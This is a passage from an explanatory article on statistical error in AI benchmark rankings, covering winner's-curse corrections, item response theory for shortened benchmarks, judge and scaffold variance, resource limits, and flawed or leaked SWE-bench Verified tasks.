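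### Testing the correction

To check the correction on real data, the researchers split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustments on one half, then looked up the same models' scores on the other half. The ranking did not use those scores, so the winner's curse does not affect them.

The correction cut the average error in the first-placed model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, or by about 70%. It cut the errors for second to fifth place by between 47% and 55%. Halving a benchmark increases the inflation by a factor of about 1.4, so the errors on full benchmarks should be smaller.

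These figures are averages over many splits of each benchmark, so they show that the correction removes most of the systematic error, but not that each corrected score is accurate. The correction also works better for some ranks than others. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the average error in the first-place score from 1.96 to 0.18 points, but the second-place score went from an average of 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low.

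A simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true scores were known, compared the new method with alternatives. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The new method reduced this bias to 0.21 points, the ordinary bootstrap to 0.46, and a form of shrinkage to 1.10. Shrinkage probably did badly because the 173 entries differ so widely that it treated nearly all the variation as differences in skill, even though the leaders were close. The winner's typical error, which includes random error in both directions, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points with the new method.

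### The audit of 14 benchmarks

The researchers then applied the method to the full benchmarks. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service. In AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, language models grade the answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjustment (points) | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | −0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8% | −1.09 | 6 |
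| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | −0.63 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | −1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | −0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | −3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | −2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | −0.18 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | −0.54 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | −0.09 | 2 |
| LiveBench, three categories | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | −0.12 | 1 |
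| LiveBench coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | −1.11 | 2 |
| LiveBench language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | −1.90 | 4 |
| LiveBench instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | −3.86 | 19 |

Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the top tier, and seven have adjustments above 1 point. The two largest adjustments are on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom has as many tasks as Tau2 Retail, but its adjustment is much smaller because its leader is well ahead.

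On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place. They ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry ranked first in 26.4%. Both leaders had rank intervals of 1 to 6, and two entries tied for ninth had intervals of 5 to 21. The top tier, based on 80% intervals, contains 13 entries. It would contain 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals.

In 2025, the highest score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation estimated for the leaders in February 2026, so each is weak evidence of progress on its own. They weren't necessarily luck, though, because the earlier records were probably inflated too, and some of the inflation cancels out of each increase. A paired test between each new leader and the previous one would be a better check.

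### Tasks needed to limit the inflation

The number of tasks needed to keep the inflation below a target follows from how luck shrinks. Suppose the leading models are exactly tied, and let σ be the standard deviation of a model's marks on single tasks. The luck in its score over N tasks then has a standard deviation of σ/√N. The winner's average luck is a fixed multiple of this, which depends on how many models are tied and how similar their results are. If δ is σ times that multiple,

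inflation ≈ δ/√N

For the inflation to be no more than a target ε, √N has to be at least δ/ε, so

N ≥ (δ/ε)²

Halving the inflation therefore takes four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers estimate δ at about 25 points by multiplying the 1.12-point inflation at first place by √500.

| Target inflation | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 158 |
| 1 point | 631 |
| 0.5 points | 2,522 |
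| 0.25 points | 10,086 |
| 0.1 points | 63,035 |

The 1.12 points apply to first place alone, while the audit's 0.90 is an average over the two tied leaders' positions. Using 0.90 instead would lower all these counts by about 35%.

Correcting a score takes far fewer tasks than determining a rank. About 630 tasks reduce the inflation to 1 point, but detecting a 1-point gap between two models that score about 79% takes about 13,000 tasks, according to the formula for paired comparisons. If the leading models really are tied, adding tasks will keep reducing the inflation but will never identify one model as the best.

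### Limits of the method

The proof assumes that models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups. The researchers call this an idealisation, since real models usually differ at least slightly. When the differences are about as large as the noise, the correction can remove too little or too much. In the two-model example with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points although there was almost no inflation to remove.

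The size of the draws is also a judgement call. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation at first place rises from 1.12 points at the default size to 1.91 with draws of 12 tasks. On each of the 14 benchmarks, the default gives the smallest adjustment of the six sizes tried, so the audit may understate the inflation where many models are nearly tied.

The method treats tasks as independent. Allowing results on tasks from the same software project to be correlated hardly changed the inflation on SWE-bench Verified, but it shrank the top tier from 13 entries to four. On Tau2 Telecom, a similar change raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Neither result is precise, because SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects and Tau2 Telecom only three types of problem, but tiers are clearly more sensitive to such choices than the score adjustments are. The 80% rank intervals describe how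 the ranks vary between draws, and 80% of them won't necessarily contain the true rank.

The audit uses one fixed set of published results and does not measure run-to-run variance separately. The estimates already include some of that variance, but the method cannot show how the ranking would change if every model attempted the same tasks again, and it misses anything that raises or lowers scores across a whole run. It also does not correct for developers who submit only their best result, so the true inflation could be larger than the estimate.

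## Whether better-chosen items can replace more items

An item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't help rank them. Suppose a 500-item benchmark has 200 items that all the models solve and 50 that none of them solve. The paired test counts only the items on which two models disagree, so dropping those 250 items would halve the benchmark's length without changing any comparison. Several research groups have tried to find the informative items and discard the rest, and some report reductions of about 99%.

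### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes each item with two numbers. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b. A model with ability θ answers correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

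This is the two-parameter model. The Rasch model is the special case in which all items have the same discrimination.

Analysts estimate a and b for each item from the results of many earlier models, usually on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. They then estimate a new model's ability as the value of θ that best fits its right and wrong answers. Right answers on highly discriminating items count for more, so two models with the same number of right answers can have different estimated abilities.

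The information an item provides about a model's ability is

I = a² p(1 − p)

The information from each item adds to a total, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total. The table compares four items for a model with an ability of 0.

| Item | a | b | Chance of success | Information | Items of this kind for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
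| Easy | 1.5 | −2 | 95% | 0.10 | 110 |
| Matched | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 20 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 110 |
| Matched, weakly discriminating | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 178 |

An item whose difficulty matches a model's ability gives more information than five that are too easy or too hard for it, provided that the matched item discriminates well. Guessing makes hard items even less informative. On a four-option question, a model that doesn't know the answer can guess correctly a quarter of the time, which cuts the hard item's information from 0.10 to about 0.013.

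Even with ideal items, comparing two models of similar ability takes hundreds of items. Suppose the models have abilities 0.2 apart, on either side of 0. Their scores would differ by 1.4 points on the easy or hard items and by 7.5 points on the matched items. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 3,900 easy or hard items, or 700 matched ones, according to the sample-size formula for two models.

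### Estimating a score from 100 items

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated AI models' scores on MMLU's about 14,000 questions from 100 of them. They fitted an item response theory model with several kinds of ability to the results of about 300 AI models. They grouped questions with similar parameters into 100 clusters, kept the question closest to the centre of each, and weighted it by its cluster's share of the benchmark. Their final estimate combined the weighted score with the fitted model's predictions for the questions that the AI model being tested had not answered.

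The method was tested on about 100 other models, chosen either at random or because they were the most recent. The average error was about 2 points in both cases, and when the models were chosen at random, it exceeded 4 points for only one of them. By the formula for a proportion, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.8 points for a model that scores 65%. Matching the 2-point error that the method achieved with 100 questions would take about 360 random ones.

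At best, a method like this recovers the score on the full benchmark, including that score's item sampling error. It reduces the number of items each model has to answer, but it cannot make up for a full benchmark that has too few items.

A 100-item estimate also needs a margin of error, and a margin calculated from the fitted model can be wrong if the model fits poorly. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents a method that avoids this problem. It predicts a new model's answers from earlier models' results, then picks questions one at a time, favouring those expected to improve the estimate most. After each answer, it corrects the estimate by the prediction's error divided by the probability of having picked that question. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. With enough questions the confidence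 interval is also valid, though poor predictions make it wider. In the paper's tests, the method needed as few as a fifth of the questions that random sampling needed for the same precision. The interval is for one model's score on the existing questions, not for its rank.

### Choosing items for each model

No fixed set of items can match both weak and strong models, so in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) gave each model its own items, as some computerised school exams do. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on each of six benchmarks. Their procedure estimates a new model's ability after every answer, then picks the unused item that gives the most information at that ability. A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

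They tested the procedure on versions of six models saved during training, using two measures for which lower is better. Rank distance is how far a version's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same ability. Variation is how much measured performance jumps between successive versions, relative to its overall change.

| Measure | Items and scoring | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
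|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random items, ordinary score | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Items chosen for each model, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation | Random items, ordinary score | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, estimated ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Items chosen for each model, estimated ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

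With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring by ability, and by 500 items the choice of items hardly affected rank distance. Choosing items for each model had a much larger effect on variation, roughly halving it even at 500 items. It also avoided faulty questions, which tend to be poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in sets chosen for the model.

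Choosing items well can greatly reduce the number needed when the aim is to recover a score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that about ten items chosen this way were enough for several safety benchmarks, a reduction of 97% to 99%.

Neither result shows that a few items can rank models of similar ability. A model changes a lot during training, so most of the versions that Hofmann and colleagues compared were probably far apart in ability. Giving each model different items also rules out the ordinary paired test, so the comparison depends on accurate estimates of item difficulty. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) list this as a drawback of adaptive testing in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. They also note that methods that stop testing once a result is clear may need almost the full benchmark when models are close.

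### Ordering close models

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small sets of items put models in the right order. They used stored results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on MMLU-Pro, BIG-bench Hard and GPQA. In each of 50 trials, they used some of the models to pick items, then compared pairs of the remaining models. For each selection method and set size, they found the smallest score gap on the full benchmark at which the small set ordered a pair correctly at least 80% of the time.

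With ten items, no method reliably ordered models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, 6 points on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 points on GPQA. The best method at this size was Anchor Points, which groups items by how confident earlier models were in the right answer and keeps one from each group. On MMLU, it required a gap of 3 points to order models reliably, compared with 12.5 for the selection method from *tinyBenchmarks* and 20 for random choice.

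The advantage disappeared as the sets grew. At about 250 items, random choice was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could order models about 2 points apart. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points did worst. Nearly half of its groups then contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half the benchmark, so a few of the chosen items had to represent many others.

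Ordering a pair correctly 80% of the time is a much looser standard than detecting a significant difference. If models 2 points apart are ordered correctly 80% of the time, the gap is 0.84 standard errors, so the standard error is about 2.4 points. Detecting a significant difference with 80% power requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, or 6.7 points. The 250 items are therefore enough to make a good guess about which of two models 2 points apart is better, but too few to claim it with confidence.

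Small sets do worst at comparing similar models, which buyers often care about. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. With 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were still too close.

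A method for choosing items can estimate scores well but order models badly, or the reverse, because errors that affect both models equally don't change the gap between them. If a set of items is too easy and raises both scores by 5 points, the order is still right. A set that raises the weaker model's score by 2 points and lowers the stronger model's by 2 has smaller errors, but it reverses a 3-point gap. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random selection but was better at ordering pairs of models.

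The formula for paired comparisons gives the size of this effect. Suppose two models each score about 50% on 100 random items, and their marks correlate at 0.5. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and so does the gap between the scores. Half of the error variance in each score is common to both models. A selection method that removed all of this common error would cut the standard error of each score to 3.5 points, but the standard error of the gap would stay at 5.

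In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) identify this common error as a main reason why a random set occasionally gives badly wrong scores. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random sets and keeps the one on which five earlier models' scores best match their scores on a larger sample. Across 44 text benchmarks and six set sizes, its average error was 2.92 points, compared with 3.47 for plain random sampling. Since BestRand is designed to remove common error, it probably helps less with ordering models than with estimating their scores.

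### When the item parameters are wrong

Every method that picks items by difficulty or discrimination has to estimate these properties from earlier models' answers, which vary from run to run. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang argues that when this variance is large, nobody can get a reliable signal from a few questions or reliably identify the bad ones.

Suppose 100 models each answer an item once, and the stronger half have a 60% chance of answering correctly while the weaker half have a 40% chance. The true difference is 20 points, but the measured difference has a standard error of 9.8 points. Among many such items, some will seem to discriminate twice as well as they do, and others will seem not to discriminate at all. Picking the items that look best therefore leads to a winner's curse, in which their measured discrimination tends to be too high because it is partly luck.

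Some evidence supports this concern. Hofmann and colleagues found that the 100-item sets from *tinyBenchmarks* produced more variation between successive versions of a model than 100 random items did (30.5 against 19.8). They attribute this to using the same items for every model, since their own adaptive method of choosing items reduced the variation to 6.1. Noisy answers therefore don't make item response theory useless, at least when it is fitted to results from about 100 models.

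Discrimination also seems to be the less stable of the two parameters. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to translated versions of two benchmarks, using more than 100 language models and 11 languages. An item's difficulty carried over from one language to another better than its discrimination did. This difference matters for choosing items because the information formula squares the discrimination.

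A more serious risk is that items chosen using old models may work poorly for new ones. The matched item in the table provides 0.56 units of information about a model with an ability of 0, but only 0.006 about a model with an ability of 4, which almost always solves it. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 for the stronger model would take about 2,000 such items instead of 20. Items that no earlier model solved also cause a problem, because they all get the same maximum difficulty, although a stronger model might find some of them easy. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the item parameters regularly with results from new models.

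Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks to measure how much prediction errors grow when the new models are stronger than the old ones. In one test, they split a group of models at random into old and new. In the other, the old models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives average errors in points.

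| Method | Items | New models similar to old | New models stronger than old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on random items | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Predicted answers with a correction | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of random items | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regression learns from old models how results on 50 random items relate to the full score. It did better than *tinyBenchmarks* when the new models were similar to the old ones, which suggests that careful item selection adds little to a good prediction formula. But it failed badly on stronger models, where only the method that corrects its predictions with the new model's own answers, much as Wu and colleagues do, still beat the plain average of 50 random items.

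For stronger models, 100 random items worked better than every method limited to 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the random sample also works better when the models are similar, but their averages don't support this at 50 items. The regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random items.

Other results are similar. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods on models stronger than those used to build them. Choosing items at random beat every method except corrected prediction, both at estimating scores and at ordering models. When Ling and colleagues used older models to build short tests for newer ones, the average error was 2.27 points for *tinyBenchmarks*, 2.01 for random choice and 1.73 for BestRand. This comparison puts *tinyBenchmarks* at a disadvantage, because each method had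 data from only five older models.

Polo and colleagues' method did well when they tested it on recent models, but they warned that a rapid rise in ability could cause larger errors. Choosing items carefully can therefore greatly reduce the number a company needs to check many versions of a familiar model, but it helps much less on a leaderboard that has to rank new models stronger than any before them.

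### A few very hard tasks

Another argument for short benchmarks is that very hard tasks don't need a large sample because a model cannot guess the answers. If a model solved an important open problem, for example, nobody would object that the sample size was one. Wang suggests this belief may explain why people accept small benchmarks for agents, some with fewer than 100 tasks.

The argument is right that open-ended tasks avoid the loss from guessing, which in the earlier example removed nearly 90% of the information from a hard four-option item. One success can also prove that a model can do something.

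Wang replies that a task marked pass or fail yields at most one bit of information on average, however much work it takes. A bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and an outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits. A very unlikely success is highly informative when it happens, but the usual result is an expected failure, which carries little information.

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per task |
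|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

On average, a hundred independent tasks that a model has a 1% chance of passing give about as much information as eight that it has a 50% chance of passing. The model would fail all hundred of the harder tasks 37% of the time.

Once models solve some of the tasks, the usual statistics apply. If one model solves five tasks in a single run and its rival solves none, the lead is not significant, because a paired test needs a lead of at least six. The five solutions show that the first model can solve some hard tasks, but they are weak evidence that it would beat its rival on other tasks of the same kind. Hard tasks become more useful for ranking as models' chance of solving them rises towards 50%.

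Wang concludes that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each task will have to provide more information than a pass or fail result. Human interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems because they look at how the candidate solved them. Partial credit, as on the APEX-Accounting benchmark, is one way to do something similar with models.

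## Errors that more items do not remove

Averaging over many items reduces error that varies randomly from item to item, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. An error that shifts the score on every item in the same direction doesn't cancel, so adding items doesn't reduce it.

Suppose a flaw in the test setup gives model A an undeserved 2 points over model B, and both score about 75%. Adding items narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the 2-point error, so the interval contains the true gap less often. With 500 items, the standard error of the gap is 1.9 points, and the 95% interval contains the true gap 82% of the time. That falls to 46% with 2,000 items and to less than 1% with 10,000.

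Errors distort a ranking when they affect some models more than others, such as when a judge favours one model's style or a time limit penalises slow models.

### The ceiling with a single judge

Anand's study of judged benchmarks measured this kind of error directly, using about 350,000 judgments. Nine language models marked the same systems' answers to the same items from 0 to 5, three times each. Anand could therefore split the variance in the marks by source:

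- M is the skill variance.
- I is the system-by-item part, or interaction.
- J is the system-by-judge part, which arises because a judge is unusually generous or harsh to a particular system on all items.
- R is the remainder, including a judge's inconsistency when it marks the same answer again.

With n items and k judges, each marking every answer once, the reliability is

M / (M + I/n + J/k + R/(nk))

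A judge's general liking for a system is a single draw, whether the judge marks 30 of its answers or 30,000. J is therefore divided by the number of judges but not by the number of items. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, I/n and R/n vanish and J remains:

ceiling = M / (M + J)

On MT-Bench, J is about two thirds of M, so the ceiling is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.60. The table shows the results of the full formula with Anand's variances for that benchmark.

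| Items | One judge | Two judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Two judges with 30 items do about as well as one judge with unlimited items. Adding judges has diminishing returns too. Anand estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80 with 30 items would take 25 judges, because the shortage of items becomes the main problem as judges are added. With MT-Bench's full 80 items, about five judges are enough.

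The ceiling depends on which judges a tester would consider using. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of one judge accessed through a different provider. With only the six current models, MT-Bench's ceiling rises from 0.600 to 0.798, with a wide 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87. The ceilings for the other three sets of items range from 0.829 to 0.929. Anand treats the results from these six judges as the main ones, so a single good judge can be adequate on some benchmarks.

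Better marking instructions can help as much as better judges. Anand's main design used the same general instructions for every benchmark. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, which have a 10-point scale and reference answers for some questions, raised the benchmark's ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. It also cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 from 18 to three.

The largest improvement came from asking judges which of two answers was better. In a smaller test, four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the ceiling was 0.986, with an interval of 0.934 to 1.000. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval is above every ceiling Anand found on the established benchmarks with 0-to-5 marks.

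Comparing answers in pairs introduces a different shared error. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so order alone could produce an improvement of typical size. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this effect, but only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling the order.

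Adding judges removes only the preferences that differ between judges. They may all favour longer answers, for example, and that bias would remain. Differences in length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Length and marks were almost uncorrelated on items that set explicit length and format requirements, so writing items this way can remove the error.

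Anand's results on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had also rated, show the same limit. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with three human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Using human raters does not remove the limit either, since the system-by-judge part was larger for the experts than for the language models, and larger still for crowd workers.

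### Noise floors and published improvements

Anand also calculated the smallest gap between two systems that would be statistically significant with one judge. At the item counts the benchmarks normally use, this noise floor ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. The true gap would have to be about 43% larger than the floor to be detected 80% of the time.

Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers, and their median was 0.28 points. Most came from benchmarks whose noise Anand had not measured, so they can be compared with noise only roughly. The 17 improvements on MT-Bench can be compared directly with that benchmark's noise floor of 0.54 points. All 17 were below it, with a median of 0.17.

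These floors are probably somewhat too high for a careful evaluation, because they include the weak and outdated judges and use the general instructions. But MT-Bench's own instructions lowered its floor only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 points at 30 items. An improvement below the floor may still be real, and may even be well established by the standards of the one judge that marked it, but the published result doesn't show that another judge would agree. Many careful researchers resample the items, but this doesn't account for disagreement between judges. In Anand's data, resampling gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points at 30 items, while the full margins were 0.58 to 1.24.

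### Reliability coefficients that do not measure the judge

Some researchers have begun to use reliability coefficients to assess LLM judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points it might contain, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points were present and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

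The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the points, yet KR-20, the reliability coefficient for right-or-wrong items, was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). The coefficient mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality, just as a benchmark's reliability depends on how much the models differ. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the answers.

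Consistent mistakes can even raise KR-20. It would have averaged 0.470 if the judge's errors had been scattered at random, but they were concentrated in particular questions and answers, which brought it back up to 0.522.

A tester learns far more by comparing the judge's verdicts with known correct ones. The judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a developer could rewrite those five. Without correct verdicts, a tester can vary the wording of the judge's instructions and measure how much its decisions change, though this detects inconsistency rather than error.

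### Prompt wording

A benchmark that presents every item in the same format effectively tests one prompt. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures structural novelty in models' outputs, repeated its test with six wordings of the same request. The rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten responses per wording, so some of the disagreement is run-to-run variance.

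Even a modest effect on scores can change many ranks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, which is 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Adjacent models were about 0.017 apart on average, so a shift of 0.034 is enough to pass two neighbours. Some models moved as many as seven places.

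Developers can raise their model's rank by choosing its prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts per task. Any of the six could come first with a suitable choice of prompts, including models that came last with the default prompt. That is a worst case, but a developer who tuned only its own model's prompt could still gain several places.

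Part of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording may come from how their answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and found that programs looking for a fixed form of answer often exaggerated this sensitivity. A new prompt can lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently, and the program then marks it wrong. Using a language model to mark the answers reduced this problem.

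More flexible marking doesn't entirely remove the effect of prompt configuration. On MT-Bench, the three prompt configurations in Anand's study accounted for 56% of the variance between systems. For claims about the models themselves, this lowers the ceiling on reliability with a single judge from 0.600 to 0.404.

Averaging results over several wordings divides the variance from wording by the number of wordings. This doesn't have to require more answers, because a tester can split the items among, say, 20 wordings and give every model the same wording on each item, so that no single wording affects the whole benchmark.

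### Scaffolds

The ceiling on reliability has the same form for agent benchmarks as for judged ones, with scaffolds in place of judges. If each model runs in k scaffolds, the system-by-judge term in the formula becomes 1/k times the variance that arises because scaffolds suit some models better than others. Hardy and colleagues calculated that an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any of the nine agent benchmarks they studied. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

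The choice of scaffold can change published scores by a large amount. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst entries of models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with more than one scaffold. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so much of the larger gap is not ordinary variation between submissions. The teams behind the entries also differed in skill and effort, which may account for some of the gap.

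A controlled experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much less variation between scaffolds. It ran three models with publicly available weights on 642 tasks in three general-purpose scaffolds. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model and scaffold shares are small because most of the variance in single pass-or-fail results comes from the tasks and from chance. If about half the attempts succeeded, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds and 8.2 between models. A 2.7-point difference is too small to make a weak model look better than a strong one, but it is as large as many gaps at the top of a leaderboard.

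Running all the models in one scaffold removes the average difference between scaffolds, but a claim about the models in general requires testing them in several. For claims about many kinds of agent work, Hardy and colleagues also recommend using more benchmarks. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

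### Time and memory limits

The computers that run an agent benchmark can also favour some models. Terminal-Bench has agents complete tasks by typing commands, with limits on memory and time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six levels of resources. The model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no resource cap than with strict limits. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

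Strict memory limits caused some failures unrelated to the model, because a brief spike in memory use could shut down the task. Removing the limits also made the test easier. On one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models first install a large set of standard data-science packages, which can exhaust the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which of these models ranks higher.

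Time limits have similar effects. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 5 to 10 points. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one scaffold than with another on a revised version of the benchmark. Allowing up to 32 times as much time closed most of the gap, so the weaker scaffold scored lower mainly because it was slower.

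Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the test setups are documented and matched. It also recommends setting the memory limit at which a task is shut down well above the amount guaranteed to the task. At three times the specified resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% without a significant change in the score. Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

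### Faulty and leaked items

More items of the same quality don't help if many of them have faulty marking or if models saw the answers in training. OpenAI cited both problems when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark was a cleaned-up version of an earlier one, and three software engineers had reviewed each candidate task.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

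- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task did not require. One task's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appeared in the task description, so a correct solution with another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The audit covered tasks that o3 found difficult, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or learned them in training.

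OpenAI found strong evidence that some models had seen the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, and for some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Separately, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the software version that introduced it.

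Test tasks that leak into training data can distort a ranking. Models train on different data, so some may have memorised a task that others haven't, which gives them an advantage. The standard error doesn't include this advantage, and adding more leaked tasks wouldn't remove it.

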